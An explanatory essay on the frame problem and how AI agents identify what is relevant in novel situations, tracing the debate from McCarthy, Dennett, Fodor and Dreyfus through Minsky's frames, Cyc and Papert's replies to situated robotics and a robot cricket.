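# Context, relevance and the limits of AI agents in novel situations

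## What context and relevance mean for an agent

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions towards a goal. Examples include a household robot and a language model that helps customers by looking up orders and issuing refunds. An agent has access to far more information than it can use, so it has to pick out what matters in its situation. Philosophers and AI researchers have disagreed since the 1960s about how a machine could do that. They first argued over programs that reasoned in formal logic, and the question arises again with agents that learn from data.

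The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes a robot that takes a tea-cup out of a cupboard. If the robot's job is to make tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled from the pot, but if its job is to clean the cupboard, it matters that the patch of shelf where the cup stood is now bare. The cup, the cupboard and the robot's movement are the same in both cases, so the difference in which facts are relevant comes from the task.

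Context is the part of an agent's situation that determines what matters and which actions are appropriate. The robot's task is part of its context, and so is a child asleep next door, if rattling crockery would wake the child. People who work with language models often use the same word for the text a model receives, but that text has its own name, the context window, which is the text or other input that a language model can process at one time. A context window could hold a thousand-line inventory of the kitchen without indicating whether the task is to make tea or to clean. *Position* (2025), a paper on agents built from language models, points out that the model itself keeps nothing from one exchange to the next. Text from earlier exchanges has to be supplied again each time, and if that text is incomplete or altered, earlier decisions may be lost or reversed.

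An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action. Programmers once wrote policies by hand, but now training usually produces them. The training distribution is the range of situations, with their frequencies, from which the training data came. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, writes this as p_train ≠ p_test. It gives the example of a model whose training ended before 2023, which may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami when asked which team Lionel Messi plays for. The question is the same, but the right answer has changed. Statisticians call it covariate shift when the inputs change but the relation between an input and its right answer stays the same.

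Distribution shift is worse for an agent than for a program that labels photographs, because an agent's actions partly determine what it observes next. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) describes the shifts that agents with software tools face as cascading, because a misread request affects later interactions between the agent and its environment. Language models remain brittle on data that differ in distribution from their training data, according to *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026). How much this brittleness matters depends a good deal on what has changed.

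### The frame problem in logic

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two pioneers of logic-based AI, posed the frame problem in 1969. Researchers in their tradition wanted programs that describe the world in logical formulae and deduce what follows from an action. *The Frame Problem Today* (1987) describes the difficulty as "avoiding having to state all the fluents that don't change". A fluent is any property that can differ from one situation to the next, such as a block's colour.

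The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a case with two actions. One formula gives the effect of painting an object x with a colour c, the other the effect of moving it to a position p:

- After Paint(x, c), it is true that Colour(x, c)
- After Move(x, p), it is true that Position(x, p)

Suppose an object A starts out red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anybody would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but only its position follows from the formulae. Nothing in them excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour, and classical logic does not fill such gaps with common sense. The designer has to close them by hand, with formulae called frame axioms:

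- If Colour(x, c) is true before Move(x, p), it is still true afterwards
- If Position(x, p) is true before Paint(x, c), it is still true afterwards

Both conclusions now follow, but the number of axioms becomes a problem as the domain grows. Every pairing of an action with a property it leaves alone needs its own axiom. M actions and N properties make MN pairings, and since most actions leave most properties alone, almost MN axioms are needed. For a robot with 100 actions and 1,000 properties, where each action changes three properties, that comes to 99,700. A blanket rule would not avoid this work. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), rejects "if anything is blue, it stays blue" because the designer also wants the robot to be able to paint things red.

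The designer needs a default rule that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Researchers call this the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic cannot express this default because classical logic is monotonic, meaning that a new premise never removes an earlier conclusion. The default has an open-ended list of exceptions, such as moving an object into a pot of paint, which changes its color. Each newly noticed exception has to cancel something the program previously inferred, so researchers developed non-monotonic logics, which allow new premises to remove earlier conclusions.

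Default assumptions can conflict, as in the Yale shooting problem, which Chow (2013) describes in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*. Someone loads a gun and, a moment later, fires it at Fred. By default, a loaded gun stays loaded and a living man stays alive, but here the two defaults cannot both hold. Either the gun stays loaded and Fred dies, or Fred stays alive and the gun has somehow become unloaded. A naive formalism provides no basis for choosing the first outcome, which is the sensible one.

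Researchers still found solutions. Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, date them to the 1990s and credit careful representation and non-monotonic inference. Shanahan has a stake in this judgment, since he had already written a book on the subject. He also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, which likewise calls the technical problem more or less solved. Chow acknowledges that this verdict may be debatable but does not pursue the question, because the philosophical argument does not depend on it.

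### The wider problem

Dennett and Jerry Fodor, another philosopher of mind, used the name "frame problem" for a larger problem. Dennett asked in 1978 how a creature with many beliefs about the world can revise them when it acts so that they stay roughly true. Fodor asked in 1983 how a robot's program determines which beliefs the robot ought to re-evaluate, given what it has just done.

The tea-cup shows why this is hard. Suppose the robot stores its knowledge as a database of sentences about where the cup is, the room temperature, the date and the colour of the tea-pot. When the robot takes the cup out of the cupboard, it has to update the sentence about the cup's location but not the one about the temperature. If a spoon was standing in the cup, the spoon has moved too. The robot could check every sentence after each action if it had only fifty, but not if it knew anywhere near as much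 as a person. Most programs of the period therefore used what the AI researcher Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, which updates the facts that the action plainly changes and leaves the rest alone. This takes little computation, but it fails to update the spoon's location.

The robot could look further, but it would have to decide how far. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Dennett illustrated it with a story about three robots and a bomb. The first, R1, has to rescue its spare battery from a room before the bomb goes off. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. R1 knows the bomb is also on the wagon, but fails to infer that the bomb will come out too. Its successor, R1D1, deduces the side effects of its plan before acting, and is still proving things about the revolutions of the wagon's wheels when the bomb explodes. The designers then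 build R2D1, which sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant. It is still outside the room, adding to its list of things to ignore, when time runs out.

More knowledge would not have helped R1D1. Dennett supposes that it had perfect statistics on every effect of its actions, including a probability of 0.997 that the bomb stays on the wagon when the wagon moves. It would still have to find that number among all the others, such as the odds of a noisy wheel or of live elephants in the room. Dennett therefore denies that the frame problem is just the old problem of induction, which asks what we are entitled to believe, given our evidence, about cases we have not observed. An agent could believe exactly what it should and still be unable to use the relevant belief in time. He writes that the task requires "a system that genuinely ignores most of what it knows" and works with a well-chosen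 portion, selected without going through everything.

Some of these arguments overstate the difficulty for machines. Shanahan and Baars call the design of Dennett's robot absurd because it works through a long list one item at a time. They make the same criticism of Fodor, who wrote that a person's whole set of beliefs is far too large to search just to decide whether clouds call for an umbrella. Size alone doesn't make a search impractical. Finding an item in a sorted collection of n items takes only about log₂ n comparisons, so a billion entries take about thirty. Search engines look through billions of pages in a fraction of a second.

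Fast lookup does not explain how a system could work out what bears on its task. The encyclopedia's answer uses the words "banana" and "mandolin". A search engine will return every page that mentions them, but only after somebody types them in, and that person has already worked out that bananas and mandolins are relevant.

Chow gives a more everyday example. The result of tonight's football match can be relevant to a seemingly unrelated question, whether there is beer in your friend's fridge, if his team was playing and he drinks too much whenever it wins. An index of facts about fridges would not include the score. The connection depends on a particular set of background beliefs, and different beliefs would connect different facts.

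Chow therefore separates the demand to keep processing small from the demand to consider the right things. The phrase "frame problem" tends to cover both without distinguishing them. Search techniques and rules of thumb can limit processing, but they do not guarantee that what they retrieve is relevant. When a program built on them does well, he argues, its programmers have usually worked out beforehand what matters for the task, and nobody has explained how they did it. Both demands are part of the relevance problem, which is how to find what matters in the present situation without examining everything that might matter.

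A machine only has to do reasonably well in the time available. Nobody in this debate requires it to consider every relevant fact, and people manage everyday tasks such as making a sandwich even when they overlook large flaws in their plans. One approach is to write down which facts matter in each context, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that recognising a context already requires a judgement of relevance.

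### Three kinds of novelty

For a long time, AI researchers could tolerate the frame problem because their systems operated in small worlds. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, notes that in a closed world with a handful of contexts, a designer can list every context and every factor that could be relevant in each. The frame problem is then only a nuisance, but it becomes serious when the number of possible contexts is open-ended, because the agent will eventually meet one that is not on the list.

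Whether a situation is novel depends on the agent. *NovPhy* (2023) reports that a research programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, defined novelty as situations that violate the implicit or explicit assumptions in an agent's model of the world. In *NovelGym* (2024), a test environment for agents, flipping a building's floor plan from left to right is novel for an agent that assumes a fixed layout but may not be for one that navigates with laser sensors. Changes also differ in how much of what an agent has learned still applies afterwards.

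The mildest form of novelty is a new instance of a known kind, where the same facts matter as before. For example, a robot that has handled many cups may encounter one with an odd handle. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that has never seen a tiger but can still classify it as an animal. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) notes that a program that plays Monopoly can carry on as before when the squares of the board are recoloured, provided that the new colour names do not cause errors in its software.

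An agent has to do more when the details of a known task have changed, such as when the tea has moved to another shelf or the kettle has a new switch. *NovGrid* (2022), a grid world for testing how agents respond to change, includes a door that used to open with one key and now needs a different one. The best solution takes no more steps than before, but an agent that has learned to fetch the old key will fetch it and fail to open the door unless it notices that the key no longer works and looks for another. What the agent learned still leads it to roughly the right part of the world, but one fact it learned is now false.

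In a new kind of situation, that help is gone because different things matter. Suppose the tea-making robot enters the kitchen and finds water pouring through the ceiling. Nothing it has learned about cups and kettles would lead it to look for the stopcock. *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) gives a starker case, in which a system that has only ever summarised web pages has to learn to drive a car down a city street. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) distinguishes tasks that lie between those seen in training from tasks that are genuinely novel.

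*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes situations that are new to the system from those that are also new to its developer. If the developer anticipated the burst pipe, the robot's good behaviour may come from the developer's foresight, which is Chow's point about programmers again. Only a situation new to both tests the system's own ability to find what matters.

The borders between contexts are not sharp. Adding a die to Monopoly is a small rule change, but it could upset a whole strategy. Wheeler draws a related distinction between acting flexibly within one context and adapting to new ones without limit.

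### Written down or built in

An agent can respond to context in two ways. One is to consult an explicit representation of context when it decides what to do. This is a separate, readable element of the system that records which situation the agent is in. The tea robot, for example, could have an entry reading "task: tea", linked to a table of the facts that matter when making tea. An engineer can inspect and correct the entry, but someone must already have supplied a table for the situation that arises. Dennett saw this weakness in programs that relied on stored stereotypes of familiar situations, such as Roger Schank's "scripts". These programs did reasonably well in situations that matched the stereotype. In other situations, they typically could not recover from their mistakes, and a designer had to patch them case by case.

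An agent can also respond to context without such an entry. Training adjusts a policy until observations from a tea-making kitchen lead to tea-making actions and observations from a cleaning job lead to cleaning. The whole mechanism then produces the response to context, and Wheeler calls context "implicitly realized" in it. Most learned agents are closer to this pattern.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, have tested whether giving an agent its context helps. They set up a family of tasks whose rules depend on a parameter, train a policy on some values of the parameter and evaluate it on others. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the aim as a policy that does well in situations it has not seen, without overfitting to its training environments. Researchers can include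 the parameter's value in what the policy observes, or train the policy across many values without providing them. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports earlier experiments by Benjamins and colleagues in which providing the value did not always help. A correct label for the situation is evidently of limited use to a policy that has not learned how to act on it.

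Agents built on language models blur the contrast somewhat. A user can type "make tea and leave the cupboard alone", and anyone can read those words in the context window. But the model's learned policy still determines how it acts on them, and no table in the system lists which facts they make relevant. Such a policy may carry over to an unfamiliar cup, and perhaps to a rearranged cupboard. Can it also identify what matters in a kind of situation absent from its training?

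## The argument that context cannot be written down as rules

The most direct way to make a machine respond to context is to write down the kinds of situation it may meet, with the facts that matter in each, and have it look up the entry that applies. Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy and Douglas Lenat each developed a detailed version of this idea. Dreyfus argued that it could not succeed outside artificial settings, because the machine would have to identify what was relevant before it could find the right entry.

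### Frames, formulae and microtheories

Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wanted to store knowledge in large units that he called frames. *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (Minsky, 1974) describes a frame as a data structure for a stereotyped situation, such as a child's birthday party. The top of the frame holds what is always true of such situations. Below that are slots for particulars, each of which normally starts with a default value that is replaced when something fits better. A birthday frame might have "cake" as its default food, which a program would use before it had any evidence of a cake and replace if ice cream appeared.

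The program also has to choose the right frame. In Minsky's scheme, it retrieves a frame based on partial evidence or an expectation, then tests whether the facts of the scene can fill the frame's slots. The program's current goals determine which conditions have to match. When a match fails, the frame can indicate what to try next. For example, a frame for a cube may include an instruction to try the frame for a box lying on its side. If nothing in memory fits well and the matter is important enough, the program adapts the best frame it has found and stores the result. Minsky therefore provided for unfamiliar situations, at least in outline, but he apologised for the gaps and admitted that he often proposed a representation without specifying the processes that would use it.

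McCarthy, who had posed the original frame problem with Hayes, stayed with logic. McCarthy, in *Notes on Formalizing Context* (1993), treats contexts as objects that a formula can mention, just as it can mention a block or a robot. His basic formula is ist(c, p), which means that the proposition p is true in the context c. Two of his examples are:

- ist(Sherlock Holmes stories, "Holmes is a detective")
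- ist(U.S. legal history, "Holmes is a Supreme Court Justice")

A program can accept both without contradiction because each belongs to its own context. It can also reason inside one context and carry the conclusion to another, using what McCarthy calls lifting rules. He demonstrates this with toy blocks. A small theory called above-theory contains the rule that if x is on y, then x is above y. The theory leaves time out, which keeps it simple. A robot that moves blocks around does need time, so in its working context c, the formula on(x, y, s) means that x is on y in situation s. Each situation s also has a context of its own, c1(s), in which formulae can leave s out. Two lifting rules connect these contexts:

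- on(x, y, s) is true in c exactly when ist(c1(s), on(x, y)) is, and the same goes for above
- Whatever is true in above-theory is also true in c1(s), for every situation s

Suppose the robot has the fact on(A, B, S0), which means that block A is on block B in situation S0. It can work out that A is above B as follows:

1. The first lifting rule turns on(A, B, S0) into ist(c1(S0), on(A, B)).
2. The program enters the context c1(S0), where it can write simply on(A, B).
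3. The second lifting rule brings in the rule from above-theory: if on(x, y), then above(x, y).
4. From these two, the program infers above(A, B).
5. The program leaves the context with ist(c1(S0), above(A, B)), and the first lifting rule turns this into above(A, B, S0).

Somebody can write above-theory once, and many programs can then use it. But a person chose above-theory for this job and wrote the rules that connect it to the robot's context. The theory also assumes gravity, since it is hard to say what "above" means in a weightless cabin. McCarthy wanted programs to be able to drop such an assumption by moving to an outer context without it. He calls the question of when and how a program should do this "entirely an open subject".

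McCarthy gives examples of contexts but no definition, and he says that some, such as the context of a conversation, are too rich to describe completely. In *Context as a Spurious Concept*, Hirst (1997) objects to treating context as an undefined basic notion that could take the same form in many different AI tasks. He argues that a theory of context for language has to take account of what is special about language.

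Lenat's system, Cyc, applied explicit contexts on a much larger scale. His team set out in 1984 to write down the common sense that encyclopedias leave out because every reader already has it. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reports about a million hand-written axioms and a hundred person-years of work. One axiom is "You can usually see people's noses, but not their hearts," which does not hold during heart surgery or in total darkness. Cyc avoids contradicting itself by keeping such assertions in separate contexts, or microtheories. *Microtheory*, a glossary entry by Cyc's developer, Cycorp, defines one as a group of assertions that share a set of assumptions. By 1995 Cyc had hundreds of them, for situations such as weddings, camping trips and supermarket shopping.

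At that point Lenat counted context among the hurdles his team had overcome. Three years later, in *The Dimensions of Context-Space* (1998), he called the first version of the scheme inadequate. Carrying assertions between contexts took so much computation that Cyc allowed it only in trivial cases. If one context contained "P implies Q" and another contained P, a user who asked about Q in a third context might get no answer. The team also found it difficult to decide which context an assertion belonged to or a question was asked from. Lenat proposed locating every context along twelve dimensions, including time, place, culture and topic. He had a reason to stress the old scheme's faults, since he was arguing for a new one, but he was also describing a system he had worked on for years.

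The philosopher Jack Copeland was less hopeful about the project. In his 1997 article *CYC*, he calls the project the most severe test so far of the approach of storing knowledge as explicit statements. He reviewed how Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha dealt with four old problems, including the frame problem, and found their solutions "disappointingly weak".

### The regress of contexts

The difficulty of deciding where an assertion belongs is close to the one that Dreyfus thought would defeat any system of written-down contexts. His example is a program that has to find the eyes in a picture. Wheeler quotes it from a book that Dreyfus published in 1992, and the argument goes like this:

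1. A feature is relevant only within a context. Two dots in the picture count as eyes only if the picture shows a face.
2. A program can recognise a context only by a rule, and the rule has to refer to the context's relevant features. To recognise the face, the program must pick out its shape and hair from the shadows and highlights.
3. Those features are relevant only within a broader context, such as a domestic scene, where the program can expect to find faces.
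4. The program must recognise the broader context by its relevant features too. It has to treat the scene as social rather than meteorological, so that it selects the people and not the clouds.
5. Each rule for recognising a context therefore needs another, and the programmer is "faced with a regress of contexts".

*Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007) applies the argument to Minsky's frames. A frame for birthday parties lists what normally matters at one, but a program with that frame must still recognise that it is at a party. For that it would need another frame, and then some way to select that one. Dreyfus recalls that Minsky expected a few million facts to be enough for common sense. Dreyfus thought that storing the facts was the easy part and that the real problem was knowing which were relevant in a given situation.

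*Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* (Crease, 2019) explains the dispute with a more everyday case, betting on horses. A frame for betting might list the horse's age, its past wins and the jockey's record. Sometimes the horse's allergies, the state of the track or the jockey's mood also matter. The programmer can add a second frame that determines when to consider these, but then the program needs a third to determine when to apply the second.

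Wheeler explains why adding more levels does not help. The programs Dreyfus had in mind start from elements that have no significance of their own, such as the brightness at each point of an image, so something else has to determine which elements matter. If a stored rule does this, the rule is one more item in memory, and nothing in it indicates that it applies now. Wheeler also reports an argument from the philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson that the program may be unable even to start. It cannot fetch each item to check whether it is relevant, because that would mean going through every item in memory, but it also seems unable to judge an item it has not fetched.

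### Holism and skill

Wheeler finds two further parts in Dreyfus's diagnosis, both from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. One concerns how much a description of a context would have to include. Heidegger thought that we normally encounter things as equipment for doing something, and that each piece of equipment gets its significance from its connections with others. Wheeler uses his own computer as an example. He is using it in his office to write a paper, which he is doing because he is an academic. The computer is also used for games, which connects it to negotiations with his son about playing time, and through those to good parenting and football training on Saturdays. On this view, significance is holistic, meaning that it depends on the whole network of connections rather than on separate facts. Writing the network down would be prohibitively difficult and perhaps endless.

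Lenat unintentionally lends some support to this. He lists about twenty things that a reader infers from the sentence "Fred told the waiter he wanted some chips", and ends the list with "etc." For example, Fred wants potato chips and not wood chips, he expects one portion within a few minutes, and the scene takes place after the invention of potato chips in 1853. But the network of facts could be very large without being infinite. The mathematician and AI researcher Seymour Papert had already objected to Dreyfus's talk of the "infinity of facts" that people can use. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) calls this the "superhuman human fallacy", because it credits people with powers that they do not have either. Nobody needs the whole network to understand Fred. Holism makes it unlikely that a programmer could finish describing context, but a machine might do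 well with an unfinished description if it contained the right parts.

The other part of the diagnosis is about skill. Dreyfus describes having a skill as coming into a situation ready to deal with what normally shows up there. Philosophers distinguish knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle, from knowing that something is the case. Wheeler reconstructs the argument in three premises and a conclusion:

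1. The representations used in mainstream AI are a form of knowing-that.
2. A skill is a form of knowing-how.
3. Knowing-how does not reduce to knowing-that.
4. Therefore mainstream AI must fail to explain skills.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is about explaining human skill. An engineer may only need a robot to make tea in the right circumstances, whether or not it does so the way a person does. Papert made a similar point when he warned against assuming that our impression of how our minds work shows how a machine must work to get the same result. The first premise is also less secure than it looks, because computers carry out procedures as well as store statements, and Minsky's matching process is a procedure. The distinction between two kinds of knowledge does not settle whether a procedure could ever amount to skill.

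### Success in micro-worlds

Dreyfus argues that early AI programs worked despite the regress because their programmers kept them in micro-worlds, artificial situations with few features, where the programmer had settled in advance which features could matter. For example, a program that stacks McCarthy's blocks never has to consider whether one of them is hot or belongs to somebody else. Researchers in the 1960s and early 1970s assumed that they could make such programs gradually more realistic until they covered common sense, but according to Dreyfus there were "no successful follow-ups".

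Wheeler adds that the designer of a closed world can use shortcuts that are unsafe elsewhere. One is to assume that nothing changes unless a rule specifies the change. Another is to write rules of thumb that direct the program to the few facts likely to matter. Both work because the designer can check them against every situation that could arise.

The programs that Papert cites in defence of AI fit this description quite well. One of them, by Daniel Bobrow, solved algebra problems written in English, such as how old Jane is compared with Mary. It could handle the language because it was built to treat every story as describing an algebraic relationship. Papert rightly takes it to show that a program can use a loose expectation about a whole text to interpret its parts. But Bobrow supplied that expectation, and it held only because nobody gave the program any other kind of story.

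The micro-worlds charge generalises from the record of one period, so it cannot establish what is impossible. Papert complained in 1968 that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from small experiments on the "puny machines" of the first decade. He added that each experiment had taken less programming effort than a new programming language. That was a good objection at the time, but it is harder to make about Cyc, which took far more labour and was meant to cover everyday life in general. People still had to draw up Cyc's contexts, and they found it hard to decide what belonged in each.

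### Solving for the parts and the whole together

Papert's memo attacks an early version of the regress. In 1965 Dreyfus had argued that a computer could not work out the meaning of words that depend on context. The meaning of each word contributes to the context, he wrote, so "every word must be made determinate before any word can be made determinate". Papert replied with a pair of equations:

- x + y = 101
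- x − y = 99

By the same reasoning, nobody could solve these two equations, because finding either x or y requires the other. Yet adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1, and neither value had to be known beforehand. Papert's other example is the two-pass assembler, a standard program that translates instructions into machine code. An instruction may refer to a later place in the text whose position the assembler does not yet have, so the assembler reads the text once to record all the positions and again to fill them in.

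The same method works against the first two steps of the face example, although Papert was writing before Dreyfus turned the argument on frames. A program can try out "face" and "eyes" together and keep the combination if the rest of the picture supports it, so it does not have to identify either one first. Adolfo Guzman had already written a program that used the junctions between edges to separate a scene into solid objects. Each junction is ambiguous alone, but together they point to one interpretation of the whole. A program that uses Minsky's frames also starts with a guess and then tests it.

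So dependence in both directions is not a vicious circle, and Dreyfus was wrong to treat it as one. The equations differ from everyday situations, though, because someone has already identified the two unknowns and the facts that bear on them. A program looking at a picture has to identify the unknowns and the relevant facts itself, and the clouds could be among those facts. Papert did not claim to have solved that problem. He acknowledged that ambiguity was a serious practical problem for programs that process speech, images or text, and that computing with many interdependent variables raised deep mathematical difficulties. He objected that Dreyfus had mistaken his own inability to imagine a method for proof that there was none.

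### When to stop thinking

Other replies reject the standard that the argument seems to set, suggesting that a machine may not need to find everything that matters. For example, McDermott's sleeping-dog strategy saves computation at the risk of missing the spoon in the cup. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this strategy leaves open the philosophical question of how the robot could ever determine that it had revised all the beliefs it should.

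McDermott answered that people make such mistakes too. Novice chess players overlook consequences even when they have all the information they need to work them out. The economist Herbert Simon had already developed an account of bounded rationality, in which a reasonable agent with limited time and computing power looks for a choice that is good enough. By that standard, sometimes forgetting the spoon does not make a robot more irrational than a person.

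In *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson (1996), who study how people understand each other, go further and ask whether Fodor's problem makes sense. They note that Fodor takes rational belief to draw on all the relevant evidence available, then imagine you planning a dinner for Granny. You choose osso bucco because she likes Italian food, raves about a restaurant that specialises in the dish and complains that you always serve her kedgeree. You have much more evidence, such as her once saying that good veal was no longer to be had. You didn't consider it, and nobody would call you irrational. If no one ever uses all the relevant evidence, there is no need to explain how people manage it.

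They propose to measure the relevance of a piece of information by weighing how much it changes what you believe against how much effort it takes to process. Suppose a lottery has prizes of $10, $500 and $1,000. "You have won $500" is more relevant than "You have won $10, $500 or $1,000", because more follows from it. It is also more relevant than a logically equivalent but more convoluted sentence, because you learn the same thing with less effort.

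Nobody can compute this measure for everything in memory, so Sperber and Wilson suggest starting with whatever is easiest to notice and comes most readily to mind. This works better than chance because evolution and learning have shaped what people notice. A moving object attracts more attention than a still one, and seeing a snake brings to mind what you believe about snakes. Several trains of thought compete for attention at any time, and effort shifts towards those producing results. This is their answer to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. They accept that this approach would cut short some thoughts with great hidden potential, and remark that an individual's chances of making a scientific discovery are slim.

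These replies remove the demand for completeness, but a machine still has to ignore the right things. Fodor accepted that human reasoning has limits but objected that this does not tell us where to set a machine's limits. Wheeler describes a dilemma. If a rule of thumb applies only in some situations, the machine has to recognise those situations, which was the original problem. If it applies everywhere, there is no reason to expect it to separate the relevant from the irrelevant. For example, a tea robot that considered only objects within a metre of the cup would save a great deal of computation and take the spoon into account, but it would ignore the child asleep next door.

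Sperber and Wilson come closest to meeting this objection. They argue that easily accessible information tends to be useful because of how evolution and learning have organised attention and memory. But they say they have no theory of memory of their own, and a robot's designer would have to produce a similar organisation in some other way. That organisation would also reflect what had been useful in the past, so it might be a poorer guide in a new kind of situation.

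### Where the regress could end

The fifth step of Dreyfus's argument assumes that the regress never stops. Papert's reply to Dreyfus's chess example suggests why it might stop. Dreyfus had argued that a precise definition of "danger" would eventually have to refer to whether other pieces were in danger, and so be circular. Papert answered that programmers routinely define things in terms of themselves. The factorial of a number n is n times the factorial of n − 1, and the factorial of 0 is 1. To find the factorial of 3, a program needs the factorial of 2, then of 1, then of 0, where it stops. The self-reference is harmless because each step leads to a smaller case and the last case needs no further calculation.

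A regress of contexts would also be harmless if it reached a context that the machine could recognise without another rule. Some researchers in the logical tradition were confident that it would. In one sense it always does, because a computer's hardware carries out an instruction without consulting a further instruction about how to do so. A programmer can end the regress by making the program treat every picture as a domestic scene, but the program will then look for faces even in a picture of clouds. The regress is therefore easy to end, but it has to end in a context that suits the situation.

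McCarthy's account also has a regress, which he rightly calls harmless. Every statement of the form ist(c, p) is made in some outer context, which itself has an outer context, and so on without limit. But a program can work in one outer context and move outwards only when it needs to. This doesn't show that Dreyfus's regress is harmless, because his is about how a program could recognise which context it is in, while McCarthy's is about the context in which a statement is made.

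Dreyfus thought that the regress never starts in people, because skilled people respond to situations without first interpreting them. He adopted the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's idea that what a learner acquires is "not represented at all". Instead, situations come to look different to the learner and call for different responses. When a response turns out badly, the learner learns to make finer distinctions. People who have learned their way around a city, for example, see it differently from newcomers, and what they have learned is in how the city looks to them.

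Wheeler agrees that this should be part of the answer but finds it incomplete, because Dreyfus describes what skilled action is like but not what kind of machine could produce it. He borrows an argument from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who held that scientists abandon an established approach, even a troubled one, only when a workable rival is available. By this argument, researchers who use representations have no reason to stop until somebody shows how a mechanism could be sensitive to context without representing it.

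Dreyfus also drew a stronger conclusion than his argument supports. In a 2008 paper that Wheeler quotes, he holds that "all representational accounts are part of the problem". But if a machine had learned to recognise parties and kitchens from experience, without rules, it could use this ability to choose among written frames, and the frames would then be useful. The regress is a problem for explicit descriptions only when the machine has nothing but more descriptions to select them with.

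### What the argument establishes

The version of the argument that survives the replies is that a store of explicit rules and descriptions cannot by itself determine which of its entries apply in an open-ended range of situations. This is narrower than the claim that machines cannot deal with context. Something outside the store has to select the entries, because any entry added to do so would itself need selecting, and the machine will attend to the right things only as far as that selection is good. A programmer can make the selection in advance for a micro-world but cannot foresee every situation in the everyday world, and Cyc's history suggests that even sorting the foreseeable ones is hard.

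This argument applies to machines that represent the world in stored, sentence-like form and are meant to show a person's general competence. It does not count against a program that does a useful job in a limited domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that classical AI is immune to Dreyfus's and Fodor's objections as long as it aims only to build such programs. It notes that some philosophers think the frame problem also arises for neural networks, which learn their responses through training and need not store any rules about context.

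## Machines that act without representing context

A machine that contained no descriptions of its context would avoid Dreyfus's regress, but it would still have to do the right thing at the right time. From the mid-1980s, several researchers built such machines, many of them in a field called situated robotics. The robots continually sense their surroundings and use the latest readings to guide their next movement. They don't use detailed internal models of the world, which, as Wheeler notes, take a lot of computation to build and update.

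### The robot cricket

A male cricket sings by rubbing one wing against the other, and a female who is ready to mate walks or flies towards him. She has to tell his song from other sounds, including the songs of other species, and work out where it is coming from. An engineer might build one component to recognise the song and another to locate it. Barbara Webb, who builds robots to test explanations of animal behaviour, did both jobs with a single circuit of four artificial neurons. Webb and Harrison, in *Phonotaxis in Crickets and Robots*, explain how it works. (Phonotaxis is movement towards a sound.)

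A tube connects the eardrums on a cricket's front legs. Sound reaches each eardrum from outside and, slightly later, through the tube from the other side. How much the two waves cancel depends on the sound's direction, so the eardrum nearer the singer vibrates more strongly. The robot has two microphones 18 mm apart. A circuit delays each microphone's signal by 53 microseconds and subtracts it from the other's. At 4.7 kHz, about the pitch of the song, the distance is a quarter of a wavelength and the delay is a quarter of a cycle. The robot is worse at locating sounds of other pitches, so its ears favour cricket song before the signal reaches the neurons.

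Each ear feeds an auditory neuron, which excites a motor neuron on the same side. Suppose a male is singing to the robot's left:

1. The signal from the left ear is stronger, so the left auditory neuron fires first.
2. This neuron excites the left motor neuron and weakens the connection between the two neurons on the right. Whichever side fires first therefore controls the turn.
3. A single burst of sound is not enough to make the motor neuron fire. Several bursts have to arrive close enough together for their effects to add up.
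4. The connection to the motor neuron tires under rapid firing and needs a gap to recover. Only the start of each burst has much effect, and a continuous tone soon has none.
5. If the bursts come at the right rate, the left motor neuron fires and the robot turns left. The process repeats as the robot moves, which keeps it heading towards the sound.

Webb tested the robot with 4.7 kHz tones repeated at nine different intervals, from 18 to 82 milliseconds. It followed only those with intervals from 26 to 58 milliseconds, which closely matches the preference of real crickets. The robot has no component dedicated to recognising the song, and a sound with the wrong rhythm fails to make it turn.

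Wheeler concludes that context is already part of how a mechanism like this works, so the mechanism does not have to work it out after being triggered. The delay between the ears and the recovery time of the connections determine which sounds matter, and the wiring determines how the robot responds to them. Nothing in the robot records that a male is singing, or that the robot's task is to reach him.

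The circuit also reproduced behaviour that biologists had taken as evidence of a separate recogniser in the cricket. When two loudspeakers played the same song, the robot went to one instead of getting stuck between them. Making one loudspeaker louder could draw the robot to that side. In another test, the song came from directly overhead and a continuous tone came from one side. Crickets turn away from the tone, and some biologists inferred that they filter the sound at each ear for the song and then compare the results. The robot also turned away, although it does neither. The tone masks the song's rhythm on that side, so only the opposite motor neuron receives the pattern it needs to fire. Horchler, Reeve and colleagues later gave an outdoor robot cricket-like hearing and a neural control system, and it tracked a simulated song over natural terrain.

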